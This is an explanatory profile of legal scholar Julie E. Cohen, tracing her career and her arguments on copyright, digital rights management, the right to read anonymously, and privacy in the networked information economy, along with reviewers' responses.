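# Julie E. Cohen: Career and Work, from Copyright to Informational Capitalism

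## Who is Julie Cohen, and what posts has she held?

Julie E. Cohen is an American legal scholar who writes about copyright, privacy and the law of the information economy. She has taught at Georgetown University Law Center in Washington, DC, since 1999 and holds its Mark Claster Mamolen chair in Law and Technology. Her best-known works are the books *Configuring the Networked Self* (2012), about how copyright, surveillance and digital networks affect the people who live with them, and *Between Truth and Power* (2019), about how law has helped build an economy of data and platforms. A platform here is a digital service that hosts exchanges between other parties, sets their terms and collects data from them.

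People who study the governance of technology read Cohen partly because she connects subjects that law schools tend to teach separately. For example, the software that controls what a buyer does with an electronic book can also record what the buyer reads, which raises questions about both copyright and privacy. Cohen was writing about that overlap by 1996 and has since traced it in constitutional law and the work of regulatory agencies. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors recommend recent scholarship, called her article on free speech law, "The Zombie First Amendment" (2015), "a meta-cyberlaw paper" (cyberlaw is the law of the internet). The reviewer thought it could be useful in fields as different as campaign finance and network neutrality, and warned that Cohen's writing demands careful reading.

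### Practice and teaching

Cohen earned both her degrees at Harvard, an A.B. and then a law degree (J.D.) in 1991. She then clerked for Judge Stephen Reinhardt of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. From 1992 to 1995 she litigated intellectual property cases at McCutchen, Doyle, Brown & Enersen, a San Francisco firm. Those dates come from an older biography reproduced in *Julie E. Cohen*, an entry in LittleSis, a public database of influential people.

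Cohen joined the University of Pittsburgh School of Law as an assistant professor in 1995. She first argued for a right to read anonymously in an article from her early years there. In 1999 she moved to Georgetown.

In 2009–10, Cohen was a visiting professor at Harvard Law School and a faculty fellow of the Berkman Center, Harvard's research center on the internet and society. In January 2010 she was finishing a manuscript subtitled "Copyright, Privacy, and the Production of Networked Space", according to *Configuring the Networked Self* (2010), the Berkman Center's notice for a talk she gave there that month. Yale published the book in 2012 with the subtitle *Law, Code, and the Play of Everyday Practice*. In spring 2023 she was academic co-director at the Center for Transnational Legal Studies in London, where she taught the core course and another on how different countries govern technology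 platforms, according to Georgetown Law's *Academic Co-Director Spring 2023*.

Her Georgetown title is a named chair, a professorship that carries the name of a donor or of someone a donor wishes to honor. Law schools usually award one in recognition of a professor's scholarship. The money often comes from alumni. Georgetown Law's *John DeQ. Briggs, L’72, Makes Gift to Endow Antitrust Professorship* (2026) reported one such gift, which a Washington lawyer made in July 2026 for a chair in antitrust law. Georgetown Law (2022) described a ceremony for seven professors who had received named chairs since early 2020. A faculty dean read a citation for each professor, and most of the citations concerned research, though one of the chairs rewards service.

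Cohen seems to have received the Mamolen chair between late 2014 and the middle of 2016. Her author note to a lecture printed in November 2014 lists her only as "Professor, Georgetown Law". The note to her article "The Regulatory State in the Information Age", in the July 2016 issue of Theoretical Inquiries in Law, *The Constitution of Information*, gives her full title. The earlier limit is less certain, since professors sometimes leave a chair out of a short note.

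### The Institute, the Center and outside boards

Two research bodies at Georgetown take up much of her institutional work, and their names are easy to confuse.

The Institute for Technology Law and Policy is the broader one. Georgetown Law celebrated its launch on November 30, 2016, with about 60 students, alumni, officials and people from the technology industry (Georgetown Law, 2016). Its first executive director, Alexandra Reeve Givens, said it would give them a place to meet and debate intellectual property, telecommunications policy and access to justice. According to Georgetown Law, the Institute now has 17 full-time faculty members. Cohen is one of its three faculty directors, with Paul Ohm and Tanina Rostain (Georgetown Law, *Faculty Directors*). Its current work ranges from a project on AI in legal practice to a "Justice Lab" for people whose housing or debt problems never reach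 a lawyer (Georgetown Law, *Initiatives*). Cohen is also a co-principal investigator on the Institute's Redesigning the Governance Stack Project, which aims to rebuild regulatory agencies for an information economy.

The Center on Privacy & Technology has a narrower subject and a more combative manner. It describes itself as a think tank on privacy and surveillance by governments and companies, with particular concern for "historically marginalized people". Its staff conduct long investigations and then take proposals to legislators. When the Institute opened, the student newspaper, The Hoya, expected the Center to become part of it (*Law Center Launches New Institute*).

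Cohen's title at the Center has changed from faculty co-director to faculty advisor, and her role may have changed too. Georgetown's page on her London term used the earlier title. The Center's own profile, Georgetown Law's *Julie Cohen* (2023), which its staff last revised in May 2025, uses the newer one, as does Cohen's website. The profile also calls her "one of the nation’s foremost privacy theorists", which is a fair indication of her standing at Georgetown but only weak evidence of her standing elsewhere.

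Outside the university, she sits on the advisory board of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington group that campaigns and litigates for privacy, according to her current Georgetown Law biography. Older biographies, including EPIC's *Julie Cohen*, also list her on the advisory board of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that works on copyright and communications policy. The current Georgetown biography omits Public Knowledge, so she has probably left that board, although a short biography can leave out a current post.

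She was also a lead author for the International Panel on Social Progress, a large group of academics who set out to assess how societies might improve. Her chapter dealt with media and communication. In an interview for the panel, *Julie Cohen discusses the implications of surveillance on human rights*, she discussed its goals and her research on how worldwide commercial surveillance affects human rights.

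### The books

Many American law students will have first encountered Cohen through *Copyright in a Global Information Economy*, a casebook she wrote with Lydia Loren, Ruth Okediji and Maureen O'Rourke. Casebooks, the standard textbooks in American law schools, combine edited court opinions with commentary and questions. The book's first edition appeared in 2002 and its fifth in 2020.

Her two monographs are more ambitious. *Configuring the Networked Self* (Cohen, 2012) devotes successive parts to copyright, privacy and the design of networks, and a last part to what people need in order to flourish in a networked world. The Association of Internet Researchers, an international scholarly society, gave it its 2013 Book Award, and the journal *Surveillance & Society* shortlisted it for its book prize that year. Neither is a legal organization, which suggests that the book found readers well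 beyond lawyers. *Between Truth and Power* (Cohen, 2019) turns from the individual to institutions. Half of the book covers who gains and who loses legal entitlements in the information economy, and the other half covers the resulting changes in courts, regulators, transnational bodies and fundamental rights.

Yale University Press sells the first monograph and Oxford University Press the second. Cohen has also posted printable copies of both under a standard Creative Commons license that lets anyone copy and adapt them for free, if they credit her, make no commercial use of the text, and release any adaptation on the same terms.

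### Copyright, fair use, privacy law and the First Amendment

Cohen's arguments assume some American law that a newcomer may not know.

Copyright protects original works such as books, songs, films and software from the moment the author records them in some lasting form. It covers the author's expression, but anyone may use the underlying facts and ideas. The owner has the exclusive right to copy the work, adapt it, distribute copies, and perform or display it in public. For most new works by an individual author, these rights last for the author's life plus 70 years. They do not include control over reading. Someone who buys a printed book may read it as often as they like, lend it or sell it without paying the copyright owner again or reporting what they did.

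The usual justification for intellectual property is economic. Cohen (2014) set it out in *What Kind of Property Is Intellectual Property?* before criticizing it. A novel or a song is expensive to create and cheap to copy, so if anyone could copy it freely, creators might not recover their costs, and society would get too few new works. Exclusive rights restore the incentive to create. Cohen finds this too simple. Creative people often do not respond predictably to money, and when someone raises that objection, defenders of the theory tend to switch to publishers and film studios, which plainly do. The theory therefore has to account for two groups with different motives.

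In the same lecture, Cohen made a broader complaint about the word "property". Lawyers who hear it think of land, which she argued is a poor guide to how creative works are made and used. Nobody has to produce land, whereas creative and technical works come from lone novelists, drug companies, and communities of volunteers in which nobody claims ownership. Using these works often depends on go-betweens, such as the organizations that collect fees for musicians when others perform their songs. Owners also rely heavily on licenses, including the terms a customer accepts when installing software. Two tenants usually cannot occupy the same room at once, but a software company can license the same program to millions of people and so set rules for the public at large. She concluded that intellectual property is a kind of property but needs its own institutions. One can accept these differences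 and still think that strong exclusive rights serve most creators well, since the differences do not settle how strong the rights should be.

Fair use is the main general exception to copyright. It allows people to use protected material without permission for purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. Judges weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
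- the nature of the original work
- how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was
- the effect on the market for the original

Courts have no formula for combining the fair use factors. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that recording television programs at home to watch later is fair use, and in 1994 it held that a commercial rap parody of a pop song could qualify. Because the test is flexible, users often can't be sure whether a use is fair until a court decides.

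Information privacy law governs who may collect personal data, what they may do with it and whom they may share it with. It differs from the constitutional limits on police searches, though the two overlap when the police want records that a company holds. In the United States, Congress has passed separate statutes for credit reports, medical records, children's data and the titles of rented videos. The Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, also pursues companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and states have added their own laws. Much of the American law relies on notice and consent, under which a company discloses its practices and treats customers who continue to deal with it as having agreed to them. The European Union has a single regulation, in effect since 2018, that covers nearly all handling of personal data.

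The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts have long read it as protecting the freedom to receive ideas too. Its text refers to Congress, and the courts have extended it to the states and to public officials generally. A private company that deletes a post or logs what its customers read does not violate it, because the amendment generally applies only when the government is involved. Lawyers call this the state action requirement. The Supreme Court has allowed a few narrow exceptions. In 1946 it applied the amendment to a company that owned and ran an entire town, but in 2019 it refused to apply it to a private nonprofit that ran public-access television channels in New York.

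Companies can invoke the First Amendment against the government. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law for burdening speech. The law restricted the sale of pharmacy records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed, and their use in marketing. A bookseller that tracks a reader's purchases may therefore have a free speech claim against a statute written to protect her, although she has none against the bookseller.

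## What is the right to read anonymously, and what became of it?

In 1995 Cohen published an article on "lock-out" programs, software that stops unapproved products, such as a rival's game cartridges, from running on a machine. She argued that neither copyright nor patent law should prevent a competitor from copying as much of the lock and key as it needs to make its product work with an unpatented system.

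A year later she asked how similar locks would affect readers. In *A Right to Read Anonymously*, Cohen (1996) argued that the First Amendment should protect the freedom to read without revealing one's identity. She counted listening and viewing as reading.

### The essay buyer and the 1995 bill

In Cohen's main example, she buys a collection of essays online. The seller records her name and purchase and puts hidden code in the file. Whenever she opens an essay, the code reports which one. It also notifies her when she owes more money. Browsing, printing and copying out an extract each have a separate price, and the code blocks each use until she pays. The seller can combine these records with data from elsewhere to build a profile of her tastes, which it can use for marketing or sell.

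Software that controls, meters or records what a buyer does with a digital work is now usually called digital rights management (DRM), but in 1997 it was called a copyright management system. In *Some Reflections on Copyright Management Systems and Laws Designed to Protect Them*, Cohen (1997) imagined one that charged 50 cents to open a short story (40 for students with assigned reading), $1.35 to download it, and 3 cents for every 50 words of an excerpt.

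She did not think protecting copyright required any of this tracking. A seller could accept anonymous digital cash, or delete the buyer's name once payment cleared. Code inside the file could block copies of copies without reporting anyone, as digital audio recorders sold in the United States already did. But she found little sign that developers were building such limits into their systems. One report for the publishers' trade association treated reader privacy mainly as a possible obstacle to market acceptance.

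Congress, meanwhile, was considering a bill to protect these systems, the National Information Infrastructure Copyright Protection Act (NIICPA) of 1995. One section of this anti-circumvention bill would have banned making, importing or distributing any device, or performing any service, whose "primary purpose or effect" was to get around a system that prevents infringement. Another would have banned knowingly removing or altering "copyright management information", which included the terms and conditions for using the work as well as the author's name. Copyright owners could have claimed up to $2,500 for each violation of the first section and $25,000 for each violation of the second. Tampering with the information with intent to defraud would also have been a crime.

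Cohen objected that the bill would protect technology that tracks readers as well as technology that locks works. Congress took the bill's text word for word from the Clinton administration's policy paper, which said in passing that copyright management systems should not compromise consumers' privacy. The bill did not mention privacy.

### Why she rejected "private ordering"

Defenders of these systems described them as private ordering, meaning rules made by contract, custom or technology instead of by legislatures and courts. On this view, a publisher that tracks its readers offers terms that readers may accept or refuse, and the government has no reason to interfere. Cohen examined three ways private rules might acquire such legitimacy.

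The first was community custom. The law professor Robert Ellickson had studied cattle ranchers and their neighbors in Shasta County, California, who settled disputes over stray cattle and boundary fences by their own norms, often without knowing the law. This worked because they were a close-knit group who dealt with each other constantly and all helped enforce the norms. Cohen thought readers were more like a tourist who has a collision on a Shasta highway. The tourist is passing through and can't call on local custom, and the locals are content to leave such cases to the courts. The ranchers also managed without the legal system, while publishers were pressing Congress for a statute, which they would hardly have needed if readers already accepted the custom. Cohen did allow that norms might work in a small online discussion group.

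Cohen thought individual contracts were no better. Market pressure would change a publisher's terms only if many readers refused them, and she expected few to do so. Most people, most of the time, read ordinary things for unembarrassing reasons, and will not give up a book to keep their name out of a database. As more publishers adopt tracking, a reader who refuses it has to give up more books. Readers can't negotiate either, since the systems exist to eliminate negotiation, and a reader who has to ask for anonymity has already lost some of it. This is probably the most persuasive part of the article, and the constitutional argument later on relies heavily on it.

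Cohen doubted that readers could instead bargain effectively as a group, through Congress. She relied on a familiar idea in economics, that when a benefit is spread thinly across a very large group, each member tends to leave the organizing to someone else. Publishers were few and organized, and could install their systems before any bargaining began. She conceded that the internet might make organizing easier, and suggested that the fate of the NIICPA would be a test.

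### The constitutional argument

The First Amendment protects speech and does not mention reading, but Cohen argued that the two are parts of a single activity. People speak in response to what others have said, and copyright law already accepts that every "original" work draws on earlier ones. She reasoned that if the Constitution protects an opinion once someone expresses it, it should also protect the reading that formed it. People who expect others to see what they read will be more cautious about controversial material.

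No Supreme Court decision had squarely recognized a right to read anonymously, so Cohen assembled one from related cases. In 1958 the Court let the NAACP, a civil rights organization, keep its membership lists from the state of Alabama. In 1965 it struck down a rule requiring people to notify the post office if they wanted to receive mail classified as communist propaganda. In 1969 it held that a state could not punish someone for possessing obscene material at home, and in 1995 it protected anonymous election leaflets. These cases fit her theory reasonably well, though the Court had since confined the 1969 decision largely to the home. All of them involved a government demanding names or imposing punishment.

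Cohen thought that readers had, if anything, a stronger claim to anonymity than speakers. The usual argument for unmasking speakers is that someone must answer for defamation or harassment, but reading alone harms nobody. A reading list can also mislead, because a scholar may read an extremist novel without sympathizing with the movement it inspired. A membership list at least identifies people who chose to join.

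Publishers have speech rights, including a right not to speak, and could claim that they do not wish to address strangers. The Supreme Court gave that claim some support in 1985, when it protected an author's control over first publication after a magazine printed excerpts from a forthcoming book. Cohen replied that the claim is much weaker once a work is on general sale. A church that distributes its literature only to members may have a real interest in who the reader is, but a publisher that sells to anyone wants the name for its records. In that case, she thought the reader's interest should prevail.

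Cohen's argument still had to meet the state action requirement. She accepted that private tracking alone violates no constitutional right. She objected instead to the statute, arguing that if Congress penalizes a reader for disabling the tracking, the government has taken part in exposing that reader.

If a court agreed, it would ask whether the law served a substantial government interest and restricted no more than necessary. Cohen thought the bill would fail this test, because publishers could prevent copying with the less intrusive designs she had described. She was somewhat too confident, since the Supreme Court had said in 1989 that a law facing this intermediate level of review need not be the least restrictive one available. Still, Congress could easily have written a narrower bill that protected locks that prevent copying and left readers free to switch off the reporting.

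### How well does the state action step hold?

The main obstacle was *Flagg Brothers v. Brooks* (1978). A warehouse had threatened to sell a customer's stored belongings to recover a debt, as state law permitted, and the Supreme Court held that the proposed sale was private conduct. Cohen distinguished the case in two ways. A reader who thought a publisher's terms unfair could challenge them only by tampering with the software and then defending herself in court. The publisher also needed a judge or prosecutor to punish her, whereas the warehouse could sell the belongings without involving any official.

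A criminal prosecution is plainly government action. But the bill's criminal penalties applied only to people who tampered with management information and intended to defraud, and a reader who has paid for her book and wants privacy has a good defense to that charge. Civil suits are harder for Cohen's argument, because every owner relies on courts to enforce property rights, and she acknowledged that this reliance does not usually turn a private dispute into state action. She responded that copyright is unusual, since courts already limit it on free speech grounds through doctrines such as fair use. Libel law also supports her argument. Since 1964 the Supreme Court has applied the First Amendment to libel suits between private parties, because a court that awards damages is enforcing a legal restriction on speech. So a court would probably have accepted that the statute was government action.

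A court might well have rejected the argument at the next point, because the publisher's software, not the statute, collects the reader's name. Federal law already prohibits tampering with information on someone else's computer, and Cohen agreed that nobody seriously considers that prohibition unconstitutional. She relied on *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), in which the Supreme Court protected a man who had covered up the motto on his New Hampshire license plate. But the state had put the motto there and required him to display it, whereas a reader can decline to buy the essays. Cohen's reader does have a stronger claim than someone who breaks into a bookseller's files, because the code runs on the reader's own machine. But for *Wooley* to apply, Cohen has to show that readers can't realistically refuse to buy, which depends on her account of the market.

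### Tools and a reader-privacy statute

A right to disable tracking is of little use to people who can't program, so Cohen argued that the law should also be unenforceable against anyone who sells a tool that only protects anonymity. Courts do not normally let one person assert another's rights, but they had made exceptions for sellers of contraceptives and beer. The case for an exception is especially strong here, because a reader who sues to defend her anonymity may have to give it up.

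She thought a statute would do much more. Nearly every state already protected library borrowing records, and a federal law covered video rentals. But these laws mostly restricted disclosure to outsiders. They let a company collect the records and often use them in the ordinary course of business. Cohen gave the example of an HIV-positive reader who buys a book on living with AIDS and soon receives advertisements from the same publisher for similar titles. The publisher has disclosed nothing, but the reader may still hesitate before buying the next book.

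Cohen's proposal required sellers to offer an anonymous way to pay. If a reader chose to give a name, the seller would have to destroy the record after payment unless the reader agreed to a specific further use. Agreeing to receive notices about new classical recordings, for example, would not permit any other use. Police would need a court order based on probable cause to obtain these records. Parties to civil lawsuits would have to show a compelling need, and the reader could contest the request. Cohen considered a complete ban on collecting names but rejected it as impractical.

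### From the failed bill to the 1998 Act

The NIICPA stalled in committee in 1996. Cohen reported the following year that educators, librarians, internet providers and electronics manufacturers had opposed it. This result counts somewhat against her pessimism about interest-group bargaining, although the opponents she listed were institutions and companies rather than ordinary readers.

The administration had also taken similar language to Geneva, where the World Intellectual Property Organization was negotiating a copyright treaty. Delegates worried that a ban on devices would obstruct fair use and prohibit products with valuable lawful uses. In December 1996 they adopted a text drafted by African delegates. It requires countries to provide remedies against the act of circumvention and does not mention devices.

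Congress regulated devices again in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, the Act prohibits making or selling tools that defeat access controls or restrictions on use, such as copy limits. The Act has exceptions, which critics consider too narrow to help the people they were meant for. In *The Farmers’ Tale*, the law professor James Boyle compared protection systems to barbed wire, except that they can also control what people do once inside the fence.

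In the best-known early case, film studios sued a hacker website for posting DeCSS, a program for unlocking DVDs. FindLaw, a legal information site, reported that a federal appeals court rejected a First Amendment challenge to an order barring the hacker website from posting the code or linking to it. The decision is discouraging for people who distribute tools, but it does not settle Cohen's narrower claim, since DeCSS unlocked films and did not hide viewers' identities. The court considered the free speech challenge on its merits, which suggests that state action was not the main difficulty.

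Cohen returned to the problem in *DRM and Privacy* (2003), where she looked to the common law of privacy and a broader conception of consumer protection. This change of approach was sensible because both kinds of law bind private companies directly, so a reader does not need to identify a government act to challenge.

### *Lochner* and the economists

By 1998 several scholars had given private ordering a fuller economic defense. In *Lochner in Cyberspace*, Cohen (1998) compared their reasoning to that of *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. The Court had abandoned that approach by the late 1930s, and American lawyers now use "Lochner" as a term of abuse. Cohen wrote that she did not mean to belittle anyone by using it.

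The scholars, whom Cohen called "cybereconomists", held different views. Tom Bell argued that fair use is not entirely free, because people spend time finding a work and worrying about whether their use is legal. He thought small automatic fees might be less of a burden and give them better access. Maureen O'Rourke, later one of Cohen's casebook co-authors, expected publishers to charge individuals less in exchange for restrictions on use. Trotter Hardy would have replaced copyright online with full private ownership. Robert Merges thought copyright owners would set up collective licensing bodies with simple price menus, and he wanted to keep some exemptions for favored classes of users.

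The copyright owners' starting point reminded Cohen of *Lochner*. The 1905 Court treated the existing distribution of property and bargaining power as natural, so it saw a law that helped workers as an illegitimate transfer from employers. Copyright owners similarly complained that fair use online would force them to subsidize readers. But fair use would be a subsidy only if the value of those uses already belonged to the owners, and copyright law had never given it to them. Cohen granted that the parallel is imperfect. The Constitution expressly lets Congress define authors' rights, so nobody in the copyright debate denied the government's power to act, and judges no longer deduce results from abstract categories as they did in 1905.

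She also attacked the economics. A market works as the theory predicts only if buyers know the terms and agree to them, but software buyers often saw the license only after paying. In 1996 a federal appeals court enforced one of these licenses, reasoning that the buyer could return the product and look for better terms. Cohen pointed out that buyers can't easily compare terms if they must buy each product to read them. She accepted that lobbyists distort legislation, but objected that her opponents were comparing a real legislature with an ideal market. Some benefits of creative work, such as the later work it inspires, are never reflected in its price.

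The comparison to the discredited *Lochner* cases exposes an assumption in Bell and O'Rourke's reasoning, but their prediction that tighter control would lead to wider and cheaper access could still be true. Subscription services for music and film have since confirmed part of the prediction by giving customers, for a monthly fee, access to far more than most could afford to buy. These services can also log every play, as Cohen had warned. She concluded, fairly modestly, that society could rationally choose to keep copyright limited and that economics alone did not rule out that choice.

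### Self-help and Friedman's reply

In *Copyright and the Jurisprudence of Self-Help*, Cohen (1998) examined a draft Article 2B of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model business law that American states adopt. The draft would have let sellers enforce their licenses through software, often without disclosing it, even where the license forbade uses that copyright law allows. Cohen compared this with the rules on repossession. A lender may take back property without going to court only if it can do so without a "breach of the peace", a limit that courts developed mainly to prevent violence. She regarded software that shuts itself off as an intrusion into the home, even though it involves no physical confrontation. She proposed giving users a right of electronic self-help where they need it to preserve copyright law's balance. The drafters later turned Article 2B into a separate model law, which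 only Virginia and Maryland adopted.

The economist David Friedman replied in the same journal issue with *In Defense of Private Orderings* (Friedman, 1998). He argued that standard-form contracts deserve enforcement no less than individually negotiated ones, and that asking customers to click their agreement makes it easier to form a proper contract. He saw most technological protection as an ordinary case of a producer deciding what its product does. He also thought that varied private terms would lead to more creative work, and more use of existing work, than a single set of copyright rules. This last point is a strong one, because copyright gives much the same protection to a pop song and an accounting program, and there is no particular reason to think that one set of rules suits both. Cohen agreed with him that the most effective form of self-help is software that makes a breach impossible.

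Friedman made an exception for software that monitors use and reports it, which he thought should carry suitable warnings. The essay buyer's file contains such software, so he and Cohen disagree about the remedy in her case. He would have had her told about the tracking, and Cohen would also have required the seller to offer her an anonymous purchase. A warning helps only if readers act on it, and Cohen had predicted in 1996 that most would not, because no single purchase seems worth refusing. People now readily accept tracking by booksellers and streaming services, which supports her prediction, though Friedman could fairly answer that many of them do not value anonymity very highly.

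## How did copyright lead her to privacy and the self?

In 1996 Cohen asked what readers may keep to themselves. From 2000 onward she asked what kind of person constant monitoring tends to produce, because she had come to think that monitoring affects what people learn to value. An economist has no obvious reason to object to tracking if people accept it because they place little value on anonymity, but Cohen thought this reasoning wrongly took their values as given.

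### "Examined Lives"

In *Examined Lives*, Cohen (2000) disputed four arguments against data privacy law. Opponents said that limits on collecting and exchanging personal data would ignore established ideas of property, restrict freedom of choice, hinder rational uses of information, and infringe companies' freedom of speech. She thought none of these arguments settled the matter. All four appealed to individual liberty but left people as the objects of trades that others made. She saw a political choice behind them about who should have power over information.

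Answering the property argument by making each customer the owner of the data about her, so that companies have to buy it, would probably do little for privacy. She could still sell her purchase history, and she would have the same reason to do so as the reader of 1996 had to give her name, since no single disclosure seems to matter much.

Cohen wanted the debate to begin instead with what people need to develop and exercise autonomy in practice. She argued that they need some freedom from monitoring, scrutiny and categorization, because someone whose every first attempt and false start is recorded will lean, at the margin, toward bland choices. In *Rethinking Privacy*, the law professor William Simon objected that Cohen was following the French philosopher Michel Foucault, whose vague idea of power can make almost any social influence look sinister. Many such influences are benign. His criticism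 is fair when applied to her claim about bland choices, which does not distinguish harmful conformity from useful conformity, such as drivers slowing down near speed cameras.

In a 2008 article for the University of Chicago Law Review, Cohen added that surveillance creates facts as well as revealing them. A person becomes a "soccer mom" or "no-fly" only when a marketer or an official sorts people into those categories, so hiding information is a partial defense.

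### The networked self

Cohen began *Configuring the Networked Self* (2012) by arguing that law and technology restrict the flow of culture and technical knowledge too much, while personal information often flows with no restriction at all. The essay buyer of 1996 had faced both problems with a single file.

Cohen traced part of the problem to how liberal political theory, the tradition that starts from individual rights and free choice, describes the individual. Her clearest short account is in *What Privacy Is For* (2013), a Harvard Law Review article that restates and extends the book's privacy argument. Liberal theorists, she argues, assume a core self that would remain if every outside influence were removed. On this view, privacy protects people who are already more or less complete. Losing it may make them cautious, but they can still choose, so it seems sensible to give up privacy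 for convenience or security. Cohen counted "Examined Lives" among the works that relied on this assumption.

She replaced it with the networked self, a person whose identity and habits form through culture, surroundings and digital networks. People are born into relationships and beliefs they did not choose, and any independence they achieve starts from there. In Cohen's view, society still does not dictate what they become, because everyday life leaves them some room. She called what people do with that room the play of everyday practice. Some of it is deliberate, as when people find ways around a rule or use a device for something its maker never intended. The rest is luck, such as an unexpected meeting or a book someone left on a train.

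The same slack matters to copyright. Lawyers usually defend copyright either as something authors deserve or as an economic incentive. In a 2007 article, Cohen complained that both kinds of theory start from a few abstract principles and so appear scientifically neutral about how culture develops. The law professor Frank Pasquale quoted that complaint in his 2014 review of her book for the IP Law Book Review. On Cohen's account, creative people start as readers and listeners, and new work grows out of unplanned encounters with existing works. A songwriter can't know in advance which of a thousand records will matter to her work. If she has to pay or ask permission for each use, she will skip many that look unpromising, perhaps including the one she needed.

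A single theory of the self came to support Cohen's work on both copyright and privacy. In a passage that Pasquale reproduced, she wrote that the play of culture and the play of subjectivity (a person's developing sense of self) feed each other. Engaging with art changes people, which in turn changes the art they make. Strict copyright interferes with this process by cutting off access to material, as does surveillance by discouraging people from experimenting. The theory is more convincing about how artists work than about how strong copyright should be. A professional novelist also needs an income, and a cheap subscription may lead to more chance encounters with art than a looser copyright law would.

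### Three conditions, and two imaginary readers

Many critics of copyright had campaigned for access to knowledge, meaning people's ability to reach and use existing works and information. Cohen agreed but thought access was not enough for people to flourish, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Julie E. Cohen on Configuring the Networked Self* (2010), a description of her talk there. Rights of access do not provide privacy and often weaken it, because people get used to giving up information about themselves in exchange for access.

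She therefore added two more conditions, operational transparency and semantic discontinuity. Operational transparency means people can find out what the systems around them do, including how algorithms sort them and determine what they may see. Cohen compared these algorithms to the laws of physics, which nobody would let a company keep secret. Semantic discontinuity, which she defined as the opposite of seamlessness, is her term for deliberate gaps in and between information systems that leave people room to act unpredictably.

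Suppose two readers have bought only crime novels for years and are becoming curious about religion (the example is not Cohen's). The first uses a single account with one company for books, films and web searches. The company combines her past choices, predicts that she will want another crime novel and puts one at the top of the page. When she opens a book about Buddhism, meditation retreats start appearing beside her search results. The second reader buys from a shop that deletes old orders, borrows from a library that keeps no list of returned books, and watches films through a service that can't see the shop's or the library's records. Her recommendations are worse, but she can drop the subject after a week without anyone having revised their estimate of her. She also comes across unfamiliar books at the library, because its shelves aren't arranged for any particular reader.

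Both readers can get the same books, so they do not differ in access to knowledge. Operational transparency would let the first reader learn why she sees the retreats, though companies could still use the combined record wherever she went. Only the second reader has semantic discontinuity. A company could program surprises, perhaps good ones, into the first reader's recommendations, but it would decide how many and for what purpose.

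### Modulation and its costs

In 2013 Cohen described privacy as "breathing room" in which people manage the boundaries between themselves and others and so keep changing. Its opposite, she argued, is modulation, the continuous adjustment of what people see in response to their behavior, by a logic they do not control. Unlike propaganda, modulation appeals to inclinations people already have and nudges them toward whatever is profitable. It is pleasant, and many people seek it out for the discounts and convenience.

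Cohen thought the first harm is to citizenship. Search engines and social networks determine much of what voters read, and they tend to keep each person comfortable. She argued that democratic citizens need some discomfort, or they will have no reason to want anything improved. Citizens also lose the ability to question systems they can't inspect. Her example was electronic voting, where trade secrecy claims had obstructed efforts to deal with security problems. In a related chapter, *Configuring the Networked Citizen* (2012), she concluded that policymakers should examine what kind of citizen technical designs produce.

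Cohen conceded that governments need certain kinds of knowledge about people to govern, and she left open whether national security might justify heavier surveillance. But she made a very strong claim about voters, that modulated preferences do not "even approximately resemble" the independent decisions that liberal democracy requires. She supported this mostly with social theory and examples, not with measurements of how much personalized media change people's views. Voters chose partisan newspapers and like-minded friends long before the internet. Cohen acknowledged that liberal democracy has always been an ideal, which makes it hard to say how much of the shortfall from that ideal is new.

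The other harm is to innovation, which companies often cite as a reason not to regulate data. Cohen answered that new ideas come from tinkering and accident, and that a system built to make behavior predictable will reduce both. She was especially skeptical of companies' use of "Big Data", the mining of very large data sets for patterns, to study people. Companies choose the research questions and usually keep the data secret. Their categories, such as Facebook's "friend", carry assumptions. A company that predicts a customer's tastes also influences those tastes through what it shows her, so her next purchase is poor evidence that the prediction was right. University researchers who experimented on people in this way would normally need approval from an ethics board.

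Cohen did not doubt the value of the same techniques for studying climate or epidemics. Her general claim that surveillance dampens innovation looks weak, because technology companies have collected enormous amounts of data while producing many inventions. Her narrower claim, that a consumer economy will favor inventions that serve consumption and neglect others, seems more plausible but is hard to test, because nobody can count the inventions that people never made.

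### What reviewers accepted and disputed

Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, wrote an essay on semantic discontinuity and summarized it in *Room for Maneuver* (2012), a post on his blog Balkinization. He accepted the central idea that as systems of control multiply and overlap, their imperfections become more important to freedom, even if some people break the law and escape punishment. He compared this with two rules of free speech law that let some harmful speech through in order to protect the rest. American courts rarely let the government block a publication in advance, although it may sometimes impose penalties afterward. Websites are generally immune from liability for what their users post, so they have less reason to police every message.

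But Balkin treated semantic discontinuity as only one aspect of human freedom, alongside others such as access to knowledge and effective transparency. Cohen had proposed it together with those two conditions, so she and Balkin may not have disagreed much. His point about unpunished violations is more awkward for her. The same gap shelters both curious readers and fraudsters, and a legislator can't tell from the idea of a gap which of them will use it more.

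Pasquale reported that the book had changed his mind about plans he once supported, which would tax internet connections lightly, let people copy music and films, and pay artists according to how often the public played their work. Many opponents of strict copyright liked such plans because they separated payment from control. Pasquale came to see that they depend on pervasive surveillance, because artists would inflate their counts and the authorities would respond by checking who was listening to what. He suggested a guaranteed minimum for artists and a cap at the top, which would make precise counting less important. This is good evidence that the theory has practical uses, since it helped him see a privacy problem in a reform meant to help users. Pasquale added that the book doesn't settle when control does more harm than the disorder it is supposed to cure.

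An online symposium in March 2012 seems to have been friendlier than most, since the list of posts in Madisonian's *Symposium Summary* (2012) labeled only Anita Allen's a critique. Allen, a philosopher and privacy scholar, raised the worry that Cohen's model of the self was illiberal. Cohen replied in 2013 that "if not liberal, then illiberal" is an unproductive way to reason. She called her view postliberal and kept much of liberalism, including independent judgment, as an aspiration that people only partly achieve.

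If everyone is socially shaped from birth, Cohen can't object to modulation on the ground that it distorts a person's true self. She can still object that many influences pulling in different directions leave people more room than one system that a company tunes for profit. In *Turning Privacy Inside Out*, Cohen (2019) conceded that no philosophical first principle yields a right to privacy, and that a society has to choose to value it. This leaves her with little argument against a society that would prefer the convenience.

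### Can the law require gaps in data?

In 2013 Cohen proposed only that regulators develop criteria for semantic discontinuity and maintain a minimum level of it. Her one fairly concrete application was to limit fine-grained personalization in public programs. For example, an agency should not monitor the food purchases of people on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for poorer Americans, in order to supervise their diets.

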